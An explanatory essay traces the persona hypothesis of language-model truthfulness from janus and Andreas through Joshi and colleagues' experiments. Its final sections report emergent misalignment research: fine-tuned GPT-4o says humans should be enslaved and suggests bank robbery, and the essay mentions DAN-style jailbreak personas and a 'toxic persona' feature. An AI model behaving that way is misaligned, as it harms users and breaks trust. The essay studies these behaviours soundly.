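# Nitish Joshi's persona hypothesis and its reception in alignment research

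## Language models as imitators of the authors in their training data (2022 to 2023)

The persona hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how large language models tell true statements from false ones, even though nobody labels their training text as true or false. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, first released in October 2023, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) suggested that a model infers what kind of author would have written the text it is given, and then answers as that kind of author would. In the year or so before, researchers had described models as imitators of authors and had also reported some experimental results that this description did not obviously explain.

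### Training a model and looking inside it

A language model starts out as a text predictor. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train it on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write something, a program repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few hundred questions with good answers. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

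Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a film review is favourable. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that it affects what the model writes.

Researchers can check for such an effect with steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs and see whether its output changes. In the version by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), the direction is the difference between the activations that two contrasting prompts produce.

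### Simulators and simulacra

In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, published "Simulators", an essay about what sort of thing a pretrained text predictor is. It found a large audience among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Much of their discussion happens on the forum LessWrong, whose *LLM Personas* page still listed the essay second in November 2026, with 729 points.

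Alignment theory had mostly imagined AI as an agent, a system that has a goal and picks its actions to reach it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model janus had spent many hours with, did not fit this description well. It could write a character who schemes and plans, but the scheming stopped when the scene changed, and it would just as readily write the person who foils the plot. Nor did it always answer questions as well as it could. Scott Alexander's plain-language account, *Janus Simulators* (January 2023), retells a case from the essay in which a user got a dumb answer from GPT, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a smart one. The second prompt changed the text the model was completing from one in which a question comes up to one about a very clever AI.

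Janus proposed calling the trained model a simulator and the characters and processes that appear in its output simulacra. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in a chemistry exam, even though a failing grade reflects only the student's ability. In the same way, goals and beliefs belong to the simulacra, and one simulator can run simulacra with opposite goals. Janus argued more generally that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, at any level of competence up to its own.

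The argument that the simulator itself has no goals rests on how pretraining works. Training scores each prediction against existing text, not text the model wrote, so it doesn't reward the model for bringing about one future over another. There is therefore no obvious pressure on it to develop goals, even the goal of making text easier to predict. This holds for a pure predictor, but post-training often scores a model on what it writes, and janus left the effect of that as an open question.

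The essay's argument has the uncomfortable consequence that pretraining can reward false answers. Pretraining rewards realism, so if people usually answer a question wrongly, the wrong answer is a good prediction.

The simulator vocabulary is easy to overuse, though. Saying that a simulacrum gave an answer doesn't explain why the prompt produced that simulacrum, and the essay offers no experiment that would show why.

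### Andreas's agent models

Three months later, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, made a related case in a more testable form. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that when predicting the next word, current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Andreas also claimed that these representations causally affect what the model writes next, which would mean that the model uses this information rather than only storing it.

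Andreas's first example is an encyclopedia whose authors hold conflicting beliefs. There are three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

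Most of the articles the network generated were internally consistent, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an O-type author. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on held-out articles.

Andreas doesn't work out how close 98% is to the best possible accuracy, but we can estimate it roughly. If the two sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap, and each token stands for one statement, then a perfect guesser who has seen five statements goes wrong only when an O-type author happens to draw all five from the same set. That happens in 1 in 16 O-type articles, or 1 in 48 articles overall, so the ceiling is about 98%. On those assumptions, the network had kept nearly all the available information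 about an article's author.

Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, which is a simple form of steering. The network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

Real authors do more than list facts, so Andreas adds a general model of how they produce text. Each agent in a population has beliefs B and desires D. The agent forms an intention I based on B and D, then produces an utterance U based on I. The training data contains only U, but a predictor that reconstructs something like B, D and I will predict U better, so training should favour it.

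His example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next word is "sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else a person who believes in sentient rutabagas would believe. That belief is presumably false and held by few people in the training data, and the model could have continued the sentence differently. Each new word narrows down who the hypothetical author could be, and the text that follows has to fit that author.

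For evidence from less artificial data, Andreas cited a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive, with 92% accuracy, although the network had not been trained on star ratings. Setting that unit to a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

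The case closest to the persona hypothesis involves TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. They chose its 817 questions, in 38 categories, so that a model that repeats misconceptions common in human writing would get them wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the larger models they tested did worse than the smaller ones, as one would expect if models that imitate human writing better also reproduce more of its mistakes.

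The share of truthful answers depended on the apparent author. It was about 38% with the default prompt, rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these last two prompts contained any facts relevant to the test questions. The model could therefore already produce many true answers, and the Professor Smith prompt made them more likely by implying an author who would give them.

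This is decent evidence that context controls truthfulness, but weaker evidence about how, since a prompt can change many things at once and the model still got 42% of the questions wrong with the Professor Smith prompt. Andreas acknowledges that the experiments he surveys show only narrow aspects of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks. All the natural-language evidence is in English.

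The two accounts share a central point, that the model should be distinguished from the characters it can produce. In 2026 Anthropic cited both for the notion of a persona when it set out its persona selection model, which describes post-training as selecting and refining one character from those learned in pretraining. The two accounts differ in scope and in the evidence that would bear on them. For janus, a simulacrum can be a person, a crowd or a storm, and janus was mostly interested in where ever better prediction would lead. Andreas writes about agents who communicate, in models that already existed, and his claims could be shown to be wrong if a probe found nothing or if changing the representation left the text the same.

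Andreas also argues that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training data, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition. In his view, only the individual agents that the model is modelling in context have beliefs.

### The puzzle of truth in the activations

On the simplest view of language models, a model trained on a thousand pages that repeat a myth and a hundred that correct it should repeat the myth. On Andreas's view, its answer depends on the apparent author of the text, but the model should still have no judgment of its own about whether the myth is true. Two papers found something in model activations that looked rather like such a judgment.

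*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find out what a model represents as true without relying on its answers or on human labels. The method uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It works on yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do likewise for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by spotting which word comes last. Then they train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by making this quantity as small as possible:

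(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the useless solution of assigning a probability of one half to everything, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

Across ten datasets and five models, Burns and colleagues' unsupervised probe was right 71.2% of the time. They left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the test tasks. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one option, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. The unsupervised probe also transferred between unrelated tasks, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

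They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This didn't work on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the wrong answers in the prompt had affected UnifiedQA's output but not the information in its activations.

This is limited evidence for two reasons. First, many of the datasets contain questions about whether a review is positive or what a news article is about, and there are no popular myths about those for a model to repeat. Second, the formula contains no reference to truth, so a direction that tracked what some well-informed author would assert could satisfy it just as well. Burns and colleagues reasonably thought that few other features would have the right logical structure, but "what a careful writer would say" seems to have it.

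The second paper tackled popular misconceptions directly. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and with TruthfulQA itself. They gave the model questions with true or false answers attached and trained a probe on each attention head, one of the many small components that carry information between tokens. The best probes told true answers from false ones with about 83% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right only about 30% of the time. (The comparison flatters the probe a little. Sorting given answers into true and false is easier than writing a true one, and guessing would get about half of them right.)

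To steer the model, they then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each head, they computed the direction from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones, and pushed its activations in that direction at every token the model generated. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, truthfulness on the benchmark rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Pushing harder made the model somewhat less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer.

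A reader who replied to the forum announcement of *Inference-Time Intervention* worried that people would conclude that Li and colleagues had found a representation of truth in the model. After skimming the sample answers in the paper's appendix, the reader thought that much of the gain came from style, because the steered model's answers were humbler, stuck closer to facts and were better at avoiding the traps in TruthfulQA. In the language of simulators, steering had made the model take on "a persona of someone who is more careful, truthful, and hesitant". The reader argued that this would not require a "truthfulness direction", although a model that has the facts can more easily simulate such a character well. The reader added that Li and colleagues never claimed otherwise.

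This was an impression from reading outputs, not an experimental result, and Li and colleagues had judged that the intervention did not drastically change the style of the answers. The same reader guessed that the automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, got perhaps 10 to 20% of its verdicts wrong, which makes small differences hard to interpret but can't account for a doubling. Another reader points out in a summary in the thread that steering did better than fine-tuning on the same few hundred examples, but worse than putting examples of good answers into the prompt. That fits the persona reading, because such examples would suggest a careful author, but it doesn't exclude a separate representation of truth, which a prompt might also activate.

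The persona reading assumes that a pretrained model can imitate one general careful character, but Andreas's account does not guarantee this. The people who write accurately about nutrition are mostly not the people who write accurately about law, so a model could learn to imitate each group separately without representing what they have in common.

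## The persona hypothesis paper, from preprint to EMNLP (October 2023 to November 2024)

Joshi and colleagues proposed that accurate writers on different subjects share features that a model can detect. Their example is Wikipedia and the journal *Science*, which both use a formal tone and cite many sources. A model that has learned that such text is usually accurate can treat Wikipedia as accurate even on a topic that only *Science* covered in the training data.

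### Personas, agents and text

They use "agent", as Andreas does, to mean a source of text that writes according to its own beliefs, and "persona" to mean a cluster of agents with shared features. The model has to infer the persona from text, which helps it predict what an agent believes about topics it has never seen that agent write about.

On this picture a persona gives rise to agents and agents give rise to text, so a model that predicts well has to work backwards from a question to the persona and then forwards to the answer. For a question x and an answer y, one can write its prediction as

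p(y | x) = Σ p(persona | x) × p(agent | persona, x) × p(y | agent, x)

where the sum runs over all personas and agents. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that agents in the truthful persona give the true answer 90% of the time and agents in the untruthful persona 20% of the time. If the wording of a question makes the truthful persona 80% likely, the model gives the true answer 76% of the time. If the wording makes that persona only 30% likely, the figure falls to 41%.

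The first version of the paper gives a real example of a model's answer changing with the wording of the question. The model accepted the premise when asked why the COVID vaccine is so deadly, but answered truthfully when asked whether COVID vaccines are safe for humans. The training data was the same both times, so the frequency of each claim in that data can't fully explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone who asks the first question probably already believes the vaccine is deadly, and that the model continues the text to match that belief.

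The persona hypothesis is that models infer a truthful or untruthful persona from the context and answer accordingly, and that they can do this only if the training data contains clusters of truthful or untruthful agents. Janus and Andreas had already described models that infer an author from context, but neither said what the training data must be like for a model to have a general sense of which authors are right. The second claim is therefore the paper's main addition. It can be tested by training two models on data that differs only in whether the truthful sources resemble each other, and checking whether the ability disappears when they don't.

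The hypothesis could also reconcile Andreas's view that the model as a whole has no beliefs with the evidence that a statement's truth can be predicted from model activations. If the hypothesis is right, a truth probe detects the model's estimate of what kind of author wrote the text.

Both versions of the paper cite Andreas and the two papers on truth in activations, and both acknowledge Andreas's input. The paper resembles janus's essay "Simulators", but neither version cites it, so there is no documented influence.

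### How the claim changed between versions

Joshi, He and Abulhair Saparov were then at New York University, Rando at ETH Zurich and Najoung Kim at Boston University. They posted the first version on 27 October 2023 and the fifth on 6 February 2024. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in Miami in November 2024.

In the first abstract, Joshi and his colleagues asked whether language models can tell truth from falsehood in contradictory data, and answered that models can cluster agents into personas. In the proceedings abstract, they took it as given that models appear to know the truth and offered an explanation of why. They also described the clusters as groups of truthful and untruthful agents, with recognisable features, that produce the data, rather than as groupings made by the model. This claim is clearer because one can in principle look for such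 groups in a training corpus without looking at a model.

The published abstract is more cautious than the first about the evidence from artificial data. In the first, models generalise truthfulness "only if" the agents share a truthful way of producing text. The published version describes the structure of the data as "crucial", though the body of the paper keeps "only if". The published abstract also adds a stronger claim, that models represent the persona in their activations and that this "controls" how truthful their output is. The paper has no steering experiment to support this causal claim, although Andreas had run a simple one on his toy network.

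### Predicting a false answer from the question

The experiments on a real language model used Alpaca and TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca each question and had an automatic judge label the answers as truthful or not. They then used a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before Alpaca had written anything. They trained the probe on half the questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

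The probe did best at layer 17, with a weighted F1 score of about 65%. The F1 score for truthful answers combines precision (the share of answers labeled truthful that are truthful) and recall (the share of truthful answers that are labeled truthful) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The weighted score averages this with the F1 score for untruthful answers, weighting each by how common that kind of answer is.

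The measure matters because most of Alpaca's answers were false. If 39% were truthful, as in the fine-tuning experiment below, labeling every answer false would give 61% accuracy but a weighted F1 of only about 46%. Flipping a coin would give a weighted F1 of about 51%, so the probe's 65% is clearly better than guessing, though not by a huge margin. Its accuracy was about 70%, some nine points higher than labeling every answer false.

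The probe did no better than chance on the instruction that came before the question. It improved partway through the question and did best at the question's end. Reading the activations after Alpaca had finished its answer helped only slightly more. These results are consistent with the model inferring a persona as it processes the text.

The probe result fits other explanations too. The activations might only reflect whether the model has a good answer available. A probe for question difficulty would also work before the answer begins and improve as more of the question comes in, even if the model inferred nothing about authors. Joshi and colleagues checked that the probe wasn't just recognising topics, and it beat chance within most of them, but difficulty also varies within a topic.

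The scores also differed a lot between topics. In the first version, the probe's best F1 was 80% on history questions and 55% on questions about stereotypes. Joshi and colleagues comment in an appendix that there might be "much smaller clusters of truthful agents" rather than one that covers everything. This is the same worry raised earlier about nutrition writers and law writers, and their data gives it some support.

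### Fine-tuning on unrelated truths

In the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions have almost no facts in common. For example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one day's temperature is good evidence about the climate. If the model becomes more truthful on the test questions, something more general than its knowledge of those facts must have changed. They also fine-tuned a copy on false answers to see whether it became less truthful.

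As controls, they fine-tuned on equally large samples of TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets where they expected no popular misconceptions and therefore no truthful or untruthful persona. They then tested every model on 83 questions adapted from a misconceptions dataset in BigBench, a large collection of language-model tests. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers with 95% confidence intervals. The researchers served as the human judges.

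| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, human judges | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | BigBench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| True answers | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

On TruthfulQA the effect is large in both directions. The improvement was 26 points by human judgment, which the automatic judge exaggerated to 35. The gain does not depend on training and testing on the same topics. When the researchers left all 283 questions on specialised fields such as law, health and economics out of training, the model improved on them about as much as a model trained on every category. A fifth of the data worked as well as four fifths, and 20 examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning,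 also raised truthfulness substantially. This is what one would expect if the examples pick out a persona the model already has, since that should take far less data than building one.

TruthfulQA questions resemble each other in ways unrelated to truth. Joshi and colleagues point out in a footnote that many of them contain a false presupposition and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore improve by learning to contradict the question. Holding out categories doesn't help much with this, because a model that learned to contradict trick questions about law could do the same with trick questions about health.

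BigBench provided a check on this, and the gain from truthful fine-tuning nearly disappeared there. The figure rose from 54.2% to 59.4%, a difference of about four questions, and the two intervals overlap for about three quarters of their length. Some truthfulness may have transferred, since 83 questions are too few to detect a modest improvement, but the result gives very little support to the claim that truthfulness carries over to a new dataset.

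Untruthfulness did carry over. The model fine-tuned on false answers got only 30.7% right on BigBench, and its interval does not overlap with the original model's. The paper therefore has better evidence for an untruthful persona than for a truthful one. But both datasets consist of popular misconceptions, so the model may have learned to repeat those in particular without becoming unreliable in general.

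The controls are less clean than the paper suggests. The first version describes the models fine-tuned on TriviaQA and MS MARCO as about as truthful as the original. The automatic judge's scores support this for MS MARCO, but fine-tuning on TriviaQA cut truthful answers from 39.0% to 24.4% by the same judge and from 31.7% to 15.2% by human judgment, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. TriviaQA's answers are true, so training on true answers can make a model less truthful on TruthfulQA. Perhaps trivia teaches a model to answer briefly and confidently, which hurts it on trick questions. The style of the fine-tuning answers evidently matters as well as their truth. If a persona is partly a style, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, then the hypothesis should predict which true answers will evoke the truthful persona.

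The choice of model is also a problem. The hypothesis is about what models learn from the many authors in their pretraining data, but Alpaca had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which gave it a particular way of answering. Any truthful persona that the experiments brought out could have come from that fine-tuning. Running the same tests on LLaMA, the model underneath Alpaca, would have helped separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

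### Arithmetic with truthful and untruthful agents

None of this tests the claim about training data, because the features that truthful sources share are hard to remove from a web-sized corpus. Joshi and colleagues therefore built small artificial corpora and trained four-layer networks on them from scratch.

Each line of a corpus is an equation with its author's name in front, in the form "agent | x op y = z". Every operator has two meanings, one labelled true and one labelled false. A truthful agent uses the true meaning more than 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent less than 20%.

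In the main experiment there are seven agents, A to G, and four operators. The network sees A, B and C use all four. It sees D, E, F and G use only the first three, and the test is what it expects from them on the fourth. The two corpora differ only in how A, B and C behave (T stands for the true meaning and F for the false one, in order from op1 to op4):

| Agent | Corpus with a truthful persona | Corpus without one |
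|---|---|---|
| A | T T T T | T T F F |
| B | T T T T | F F T T |
| C | F F F F | two T, two F |
| D | F F F, op4 unseen | F F F, op4 unseen |
| G | T T T, op4 unseen | T T T, op4 unseen |

In one set of definitions, the true meaning of x op4 y is the first two digits of x + x, so 12 op4 35 equals 24. The false meaning adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y, which gives 7 + 35 = 42. The network's training data includes other agents using both meanings, but never G using either.

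In the corpus with a truthful persona, G has behaved like A and B on the first three operators. A and B would answer 24, so the network predicts 24 for G. D has behaved like C, so the network predicts 42 for D. The result for D is informative because two of the three agents who use op4 in training use its true meaning, so a network that relied on frequency alone would predict 24 for everyone.

In the other corpus, G is just as truthful as before, but no other agent is truthful throughout. The closest match is A, who agrees with G on op1 and op2 but uses the false meaning of op4. The network therefore predicts that G, the most truthful agent in the test, will answer 42. The corpus includes the true meaning of every operator, but the true answers come from different agents and nothing connects them.

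Joshi and colleagues changed their account of this second result between versions. In 2023, after four runs, they reported that it varied, with the probability of the true answer near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others. After ten runs, they could explain it by G's similarity to A. The new explanation is better, but it also makes truth look less important. In both corpora, the network seems to find the most similar agent and copy its behaviour, so whether it generalises "truthfully" depends on which agent G resembles.

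A companion experiment tested whether a probe could predict truthful answers in such networks. It used four agents and 8 to 20 operators. In one corpus, two agents were truthful on every operator and the other two on none. In the second, each agent was truthful on a different quarter of the operators. The researchers trained the probe on half the operators and tested it on the rest. It scored higher with the first corpus, which had a truthful persona.

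They attribute the erratic scores without a persona to arbitrary generalisation, but the experiment's design also makes the task harder. Each agent is truthful on a fixed number of operators, so an agent that looks truthful in the probe's training half must be less truthful in the test half, and a probe that learns which agents to trust will be misled. The two corpora also differ in how much truth they contain, since half the agents are truthful on any given operator in one and only a quarter are in the other.

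### Computing both answers

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the network infers the persona and then computes the matching answer, or computes both answers and picks one. This experiment was in the main text of the first version but moved to an appendix in the published one. They trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, using the last layer's activations just before the first digit where the two answers differ. If the answers are 23 and 26, for example, the probes are trained to predict the 3 and the 6 from the activations at the 2.

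The probes recovered both the true and the false answer, regardless of the agent. For untruthful D, they recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%. For truthful G, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded between 24% and 48% of the time. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the network computes both answers and then selects one according to the persona. This could explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful so easily, since it would only have to change the selection.

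The training data may have forced the result. No agent in it is perfectly consistent, and even a truthful one gives the false answer up to a fifth of the time. A network that predicts well therefore has to assign some probability to both answers for every equation, which requires computing both. Real authors are inconsistent too, but perfectly consistent agents would have made a better test.

### What the toy corpora leave out

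In the toy corpora, "true" is only a label. In the probing experiment, both meanings of an operator are x + y plus a random constant, and only the name makes one of them correct. If the labels were swapped throughout, the network would learn the same thing. The experiments therefore show that a network can extend an agent's behaviour by comparing it with similar agents. This is a useful finding, but it is about agreement in general rather than truth in particular.

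Unlike these labels, true statements on the web tend to fit together, and a reader can often work out one from another, while there are many unrelated ways to be wrong. A model might use this structure to separate truth from falsehood without grouping authors at all. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They made the two meanings equally hard to compute, and they leave open whether truthful answers are simpler to model in real text. But making the meanings equally hard excluded the main alternative by design, so the toy experiments can't establish that real models distinguish truth from falsehood *only* through personas.

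In March 2024, Owain Evans, who had helped create TruthfulQA, offered another alternative in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a quick take without new experiments. He compared truthful answers from language models to the results of pooling many human judgments, as markets and averaged forecasts do. Pooled judgments can be more accurate than most of the individuals who contribute to them, so this account doesn't require a group of reliable authors. The probing experiment can't distinguish it from the persona hypothesis either, because in the corpus without a truthful persona three of the four agents are wrong about every operator, and pooling would fail there too.

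The toy agents also have no style. A single token names each one, so the network never has to recognise an author from tone or citations, whereas the hypothesis is that models do this with real text. Joshi and colleagues list the explicit names as a limitation, and reply in the published version that earlier work found models encoding properties that a text doesn't mention. That work makes it plausible that models infer authors from style, but it doesn't show that they use style to group authors by truthfulness. The researchers also concede that real truthful sources disagree with each other more than their toy ones do.

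The experiments suggest that some shared features let Alpaca group truthful agents. Joshi and colleagues' most important concession is that these features are unknown and could be spurious. For example, a model that associates truth with formal prose and footnotes would misjudge a conspiracy theory written in that style. They reply that fine-tuning for truthfulness generalises to unfamiliar data, which suggests that the features might be "at least somewhat meaningful". Because results on BigBench improved so little, the evidence for this generalisation comes mostly from the held-out categories of TruthfulQA.

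Joshi and colleagues also allow that a model might learn from a small number of statements that fact-checking sites have marked as true or false. They consider this compatible with the hypothesis because the marks would be one more feature to cluster by. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If any feature that separates true text from false can define a persona, then the claim that models need personas to recognise truth comes close to saying that they need some clue. The substantive version is the narrower one, in which the clue is a resemblance between authors. As Joshi and colleagues point out, it implies that a model should fail to extend its truthfulness to contexts where its training data contained no true statements.

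## Persona explanations of broad misbehaviour (2025 to February 2026)

Joshi and colleagues' best evidence of transfer came from fine-tuning a model on false answers, which made it also repeat misconceptions from a second dataset. Early in 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found much broader transfer. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to express hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

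### From insecure code to malice

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that had a security flaw. Evans calls this behaviour malicious in a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, because the code came without any warning about the flaw and a user might well have run it. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for three thoughts about humans and AIs, its answer was that AIs are superior and humans should be enslaved.

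Two controls help to explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment, and fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost none when the user in the training examples asked for the flaw and gave a reason. The model in the second control still learned to write flawed code, but the examples no longer suggested that whoever wrote it meant harm.

In both this experiment and Joshi and colleagues', narrow training affected the model's behaviour more broadly, but in different ways. Joshi and colleagues trained on popular misconceptions and measured whether the model repeated other misconceptions. Betley and colleagues trained on concealed sabotage and measured hostility. A persona account can explain the difference, since most people who repeat a myth are sincere, unlike most people who slip a flaw into someone else's code. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Joshi and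 colleagues never checked whether their untruthful model had also become hostile.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers can also make it broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

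Wang and colleagues scored the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Even a badly affected model gives many harmless answers. Wang and colleagues report that another team, which was trying to produce the effect as strongly and cleanly as possible, got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters.

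Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more broad misbehaviour than training on obviously wrong ones. Perhaps answers that sound expert but are always wrong look more like deceit than ignorance. The grading may also explain the difference, because the grader set aside absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those.

A replication on the Alignment Forum, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning removes a model's restraints rather than giving it a bad character. Wang and colleagues have decent evidence against this. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had few restraints to lose, because OpenAI had never trained it to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, due to a few narrow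 kinds of bad answer, and afterwards it was about as misaligned as the fine-tuned ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a worked example, so they suspect that training drew on something the model already represented. In their reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character that users had long asked chatbots to play to get around the chatbots' rules.

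*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* gives much the same explanation, that training on insecure code amplifies "a latent misaligned persona" that prefers such code. To test such an explanation, researchers need to find the persona inside the model and change it.

### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that describes a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large vocabulary:

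a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training makes the sum match a as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Each direction with its f is called a feature. Because so few features are active at once, researchers can often work out what one represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

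The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, since they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form in pretraining. They then looked for the features behind the misalignment as follows:

1. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and computed how much each feature's average activation had changed.
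2. They ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.
4. They read the documents and chats that activated those ten most strongly.

The most powerful was feature 10, which had the tenth-largest increase in activation. In pretraining documents it responds mostly to speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to prompts that get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation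 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

This is the steering experiment that Joshi and colleagues lacked, and it is good evidence that a feature from pretraining can cause the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning created nothing new. An autoencoder trained on pretraining data learns features suited to that data, so the method was likely to describe the change in terms of what the model had already learned.

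The misalignment was also easy to undo. The researchers took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. (They give the total as 120 examples, though 35 times 4 is 140.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure programs. This is easier to understand if the general misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are partly separate, with the misalignment belonging to a persona that training can select or drop. Joshi and colleagues had likewise needed only a small sample to make Alpaca more truthful.

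### Malice without more factual errors

Wang and colleagues tested their features on a wider range of bad behaviour, and steering towards them did not appear to increase every kind of falsehood. It should have done so if a single untruthful persona were behind all of a model's falsehoods.

| Feature | Text that activates it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 10, toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters | Steering increased illegal advice but not factual errors |
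| 31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | Steering increased factual errors |
| 55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters | Steering increased satirical or absurd answers |
| 249, understatement | Fiction that plays events down | More active after training on subtly wrong advice |

The villain persona recommends crimes without getting more facts wrong, but the sarcastic persona does get facts wrong. A sarcastic writer usually knows the truth and deliberately says something else. Such a writer is very different from the sincere believer in a myth that Joshi and colleagues had in mind, and a model could learn to imitate one without the other.

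An appendix complicates this a little by showing that the toxic persona is untruthful in some ways but not in others. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about events after its training data ended, steering it towards the persona made it invent more answers rather than say it didn't know. Steering did not make it more likely to give confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have.

I don't think this refutes the persona hypothesis, which allows for several clusters of untruthful agents. But it is evidence against treating "the untruthful persona" as one thing, which the contrast between true and false fine-tuning data encourages. The ten features are also a biased sample, because the researchers chose them for producing malice. A feature for sincere but mistaken people could exist without being among the ten.

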